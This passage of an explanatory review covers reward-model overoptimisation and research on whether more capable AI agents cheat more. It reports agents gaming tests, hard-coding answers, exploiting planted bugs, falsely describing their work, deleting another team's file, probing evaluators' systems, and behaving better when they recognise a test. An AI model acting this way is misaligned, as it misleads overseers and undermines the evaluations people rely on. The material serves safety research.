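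### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust a language model directly on people's comparisons, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in DPO and two related methods, even without a separate reward model to hack.

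In one study, Pythia language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged how often their summaries were better than those in the dataset. Most of the models allowed to move far from the starting policy performed best after training on a quarter of the data or less, then got worse.

The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, moved furthest from its starting policy and performed worst. The largest model was less prone to overoptimise and showed little or no overoptimisation with one of the three methods. Smaller models also relied more on length, a simple feature that is easy to learn from comparisons.

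This experiment can't separate the effect of a stronger optimiser from that of a better proxy, because in these methods the same network produces the answers and, through the change in its probabilities, acts as an implicit reward model. Making the network larger therefore improves both. Larger reward models reduced overoptimisation in the earlier study, so the apparent benefit of capability here may come from the better proxy.

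Rafailov and colleagues use a small example to explain how things can go wrong. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. DPO's training loss is at its minimum if the model gives each of those two answers half the time, but also if it always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible answers, so training can shift probability towards many that nobody has compared with any other.

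The reinforcement-learning law fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation.

### How much does more feedback help?

Steinhardt asked how much human feedback is enough. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Above that threshold, more data helped, but the coefficients did not follow a clean trend. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while repeating the same data four times made no difference.

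They also used their reinforcement-learning law to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh feedback during training. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the gain increases by βd log k. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from a single reward model falls to zero at d = 7.4, but replacing the model halfway would leave a gain of about 2.6. This assumes that each new reward model has the same coefficients, which the researchers did not test.

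Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law for the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain. The law comes from a simple model in which the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. When m is large, the best of m such draws averages about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. A divergence of K allows a policy to choose roughly the best of eᴷ answers, so the gain is at most √(2K). But M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and in this model they provide no information about the rest. If a fraction p of answers is relevant to a given question, the data limit the gain to √(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

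Once the divergence K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimisation can't add useful information and may exploit errors. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this limit by only about 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each. Over this range, the number of comparisons, M, grows 500-fold, but √log M rises only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The measured gain need not rise by the same percentage, because the fitted curve also includes a constant.

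For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, log M for 99.0%, √M for 80.3% and M for 57.1%. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M, at 95.4% against 95.1%. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √log M fitted better in statistical tests, but the difference was small.

The near tie between √log M and log M matters more for the theory than for forecasts, because both imply steeply diminishing returns and similar predictions. If curves based on the two agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, their predictions for the increase from 600 to 3 billion comparisons differ by less than a fifth.

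There are reasons to be cautious about applying the law to deployed models. The theory rules out reward models generalising to answers outside their data, but real reward models are useful because they do this. The gold scores were not normally distributed in the four questions that the researchers checked. No people labelled the comparisons, and the experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model instead of training a policy. The law also describes the best gain available, not how quickly results get worse once optimisation goes too far.

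### Reward models from different families

Gao and colleagues compared reward models that differed in size but shared a design and training data. Results are less orderly across the published reward models that developers choose from. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these models on RewardHackBench, a collection of 1,203 pairs of answers. Each pair contains a good answer and a flawed one designed to appeal to a reward model, for example by citing false authority or leaving out necessary caveats. In the legal and policy questions, the two answers are about equally long.

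The largest model, InternLM2 with 20 billion parameters, preferred the good answer in 79.9% of the test pairs. Two smaller models from the Skywork family did better, with 82.8% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 84.1% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Families differ in their training data and methods, so this does not refute the trend with size. Within the InternLM2 family, the 20-billion-parameter model beat the 1.8-billion-parameter model, which scored 70.0%, but the smaller model was better at resisting one type of false authority, by 95.5% to 79.1%.

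A benchmark of fixed pairs also can't show how reliable a reward model will be when a policy is optimised against it. In the creative-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues saved copies of a reasoning judge during training. A copy that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of fixed pairs produced a better policy than a later copy that agreed on 82.3%. The gap between the largest InternLM2 model and the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model on RewardHackBench is also about three percentage points.

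## Do more capable language-model agents cheat more or less?

Language-model agents write programs, run commands and search the web on a user's behalf, which gives them many more ways to cheat than the agents in a traffic simulation had. Greater capability could lead them to cheat less by making them better at doing tasks honestly, or to cheat more by making them better at finding exploits, which is why expectations about Steinhardt's question differ. It could also help them recognise when they are being tested, and they may then behave better. This makes the question harder to answer, because the measured rate of cheating can fall without the real rate falling.

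### Passing visible tests and failing hidden ones

For *SpecBench*, released in May 2026, researchers at Weco AI asked coding agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that it could run while it worked. The visible tests check features one at a time, and hidden tests check them in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in a single query. The specification requires these combinations, so a correct program passes both sets of tests.

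The researchers measured reward hacking by the gap

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, had smaller gaps on average.

The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution (the paper's abstract gives 28). On that trend, the 90th percentile would be about 50 points higher for the kernel than for the parser. But individual runs varied widely, and program length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

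The result for stronger models is weaker evidence about cheating than it looks. Every model passed almost all the visible tests, so the gap is close to 100% minus the hidden pass rate. If two agents each pass 98% of the visible tests, but one passes 90% of the hidden tests and the other 60%, their gaps are 8 and 38 points. The agent with the larger gap may have cheated, or it may have attempted the task honestly and written a program whose parts don't work together.

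In *SpecBench*, one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. Other agents built features that worked separately but did not share data. A weak programmer can make that mistake without trying to cheat, and is more likely to make it in a long program. The gap therefore shows how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but not how often agents exploit the tests on purpose. MMLU is also a coarse measure of capability here, since it tests academic knowledge much more than the ability to build software.

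A reviewer who reads the code can separate the two cases better. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily copy the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. A language-model judge detected unambiguous cheating very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only a little.

*SpecBench* also tracked the gap as the same agents spent more steps improving their programs, a comparison that depends less on differences in ability. Extra steps did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. An agent does not become a weaker programmer as it works, so the growth suggests that some of its later changes helped only with the visible tests.

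### Planted exploits and harder tasks

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text-based games and had software record each use, so they did not have to guess why an agent failed. In a single-player game, the agent could open a hidden file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's code. In a two-player game, it could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

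The researchers varied difficulty by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. They ran five models at five difficulty levels of each game, ten times per level. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. Because the models and exploits stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that agents cheat more when they are less likely to succeed honestly. Explicit instructions not to hack reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

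Any given game is easier for a more capable model, so this result suggests that such a model would cheat less on a fixed benchmark. It might not cheat less in practice, because people tend to give more capable models harder work.

Roth and colleagues also compared 12 models on 21 games. They reported how often each model used an exploit at least once in a series of three games, and how often it won the games in which it used none (its honest win rate). The correlation between the two is about 0.3 across all 12 models, but below 0.1 without Gemma 4, which won least often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 had the highest honest win rates, at 58.3% and 56.9%, yet Sonnet cheated in 9.5% of its series and GLM in 25.9%. Honest win rates are an imperfect measure of skill, because if a model cheats in the hardest games, only the easier ones are counted. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026)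 has since extended the method to real programming tasks.

### Training models of different sizes

Models from different developers differ in much more than capability, so a cleaner comparison is to give models of several sizes from one family the same training on a faulty reward. Two recent studies did this and found opposite trends.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen3-VL models on a task where they were meant to answer harmless requests about images and refuse risky ones. An "outcome-only" reward scored the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. An "answer-aware" reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer.

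A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family judged the responses. The hacking rate is the share it classed as reward hacking. The worse rate is the share it scored below the tested model's responses from before reinforcement learning.

| Parameters | Hacking rate, outcome-only reward | Hacking rate, answer-aware reward | Worse rate, answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
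| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

Larger models hacked less with both rewards, but size did not make up for the flaws of the outcome-only reward. With that reward, the largest model still had a "worse rate" of 54.9%, meaning that training had made more than half of its responses worse. It also hacked slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the answer-aware reward.

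Adding information to the reward did not always reduce hacking. When Yao and colleagues also gave credit for visual evidence, which they checked by searching for keywords, the hacking rate rose by 2 to 4 points at every model size, apparently because a model could earn the credit by naming objects without using the image properly. The study covers one model family and relies on an AI judge, whose errors could affect all these rates.

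*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the coding study with the threshold-like pattern, found that larger models hacked more. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three known exploits, one of which was to return an object that Python treats as equal to any expected answer. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests but under 10% on a complete set. By the end of training, the hack rate was 8% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. Three sizes are too few to show whether the rate climbs steadily or jumps somewhere between 1.5 and 7 billion.

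The two studies may disagree because their exploits differ in difficulty. Even a small model can learn to refuse almost everything, so extra capability mostly helps with the honest task. Fooling a test program takes some programming knowledge, which the smallest coding model may have lacked. The honest coding task was also hard. The 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% about 100 steps into training, then fell to 12% as the model came to rely on hacking.

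A model that can find an exploit won't necessarily use it. Partway through training, the researchers switched a copy of the 14-billion-parameter model to a correct reward. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but it could still explain how exploits worked when asked. When the researchers brought back the faulty reward, the hack rate reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

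EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar separation between two models. After further training on examples of exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of new types of exploit when researchers told them to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. A benchmark that records only unprompted cheating would greatly understate Qwen's ability to cheat.

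### Cheating rates of released models

Cheating rates vary widely in the newest comparison of released models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, 62.8%. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was using.

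Newer models cheated less in some cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated 14.1% of the time and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, although the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

A ranking like this cannot isolate the effect of capability, because developers also train their models not to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have described efforts to prevent reward hacking in training and to reduce it in released models. Suppose greater capability alone would double a model's cheating rate from 10% to 20%, but better training against cheating cuts the rate to 5%. The ranking would make it look as if capability reduced cheating. Capability can also appear to increase cheating if a developer trains a stronger model on tasks with many loopholes.

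The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend toward more or less cheating as models grow more capable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without breaking stated rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the cheating rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI concluded that training methods strongly affect cheating. Its automated monitor can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher.

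AISI also points out that cheating could do more harm as models improve, even if its rate stays the same. In one test, after a configuration error had made the task impossible, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. A weaker model might have been just as prone to cheat but unable to attempt this.

What counts as cheating also depends on how clearly the task is described. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that a test would measure its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. At least some of the apparent cheating may have occurred because the model interpreted the instructions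 differently.

### Can low rates be trusted?

A model could have a low cheating rate because it does its tasks honestly, or because it behaves well when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice tried to distinguish these explanations for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, using a task that deliberately offered a way to cheat. In one condition, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

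| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 was more honest than its predecessor even without the warning, and it responded to the warning far more. On peralice's full set of tasks, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. However, tasks built to tempt a model into cheating may make Fable 5.2 look more honest than it is. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had weaknesses, and in some runs it described its solutions falsely.

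The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results "very tentative". The comparison used one task and one added line, which peralice chose because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. After a reader's comment, peralice withdrew the original title, which had called the model paranoid. Another possible explanation for the drop is that the model understood the task better, because a line about measuring behaviour may make clear that shortcuts are unwelcome, much as Hoang's definition did.

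Other evidence suggests that Anthropic's models are becoming more aware of being tested. The company examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits and found that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so nobody can use the figures to correct a measured cheating rate.

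*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why such behaviour might develop. The study, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, defines "reward-seeking" as how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. A reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

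The researchers solved this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version, then trained one on invented documents stating that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

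| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 points to 78. In tests of coding style, the models also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences as training continued. Their responses to conflicts between users and developers changed much less, which suggests that they had not simply become more responsive to documents. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The results may not apply to the released o3, since these versions had no safety training.

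More training of this kind improves a model's skills and also rewards it for learning what graders score highly, so the experiment doesn't isolate capability. Such training does bring reward hacking closer to adversarial Goodhart effects, in which a policy manipulates its proxy. The late version broke its promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, compared with 24% for the early version. An honesty test with an obvious grader could therefore rank the late version as safer, even though it broke its promise more than twice as often when it believed the grader rewarded completion.
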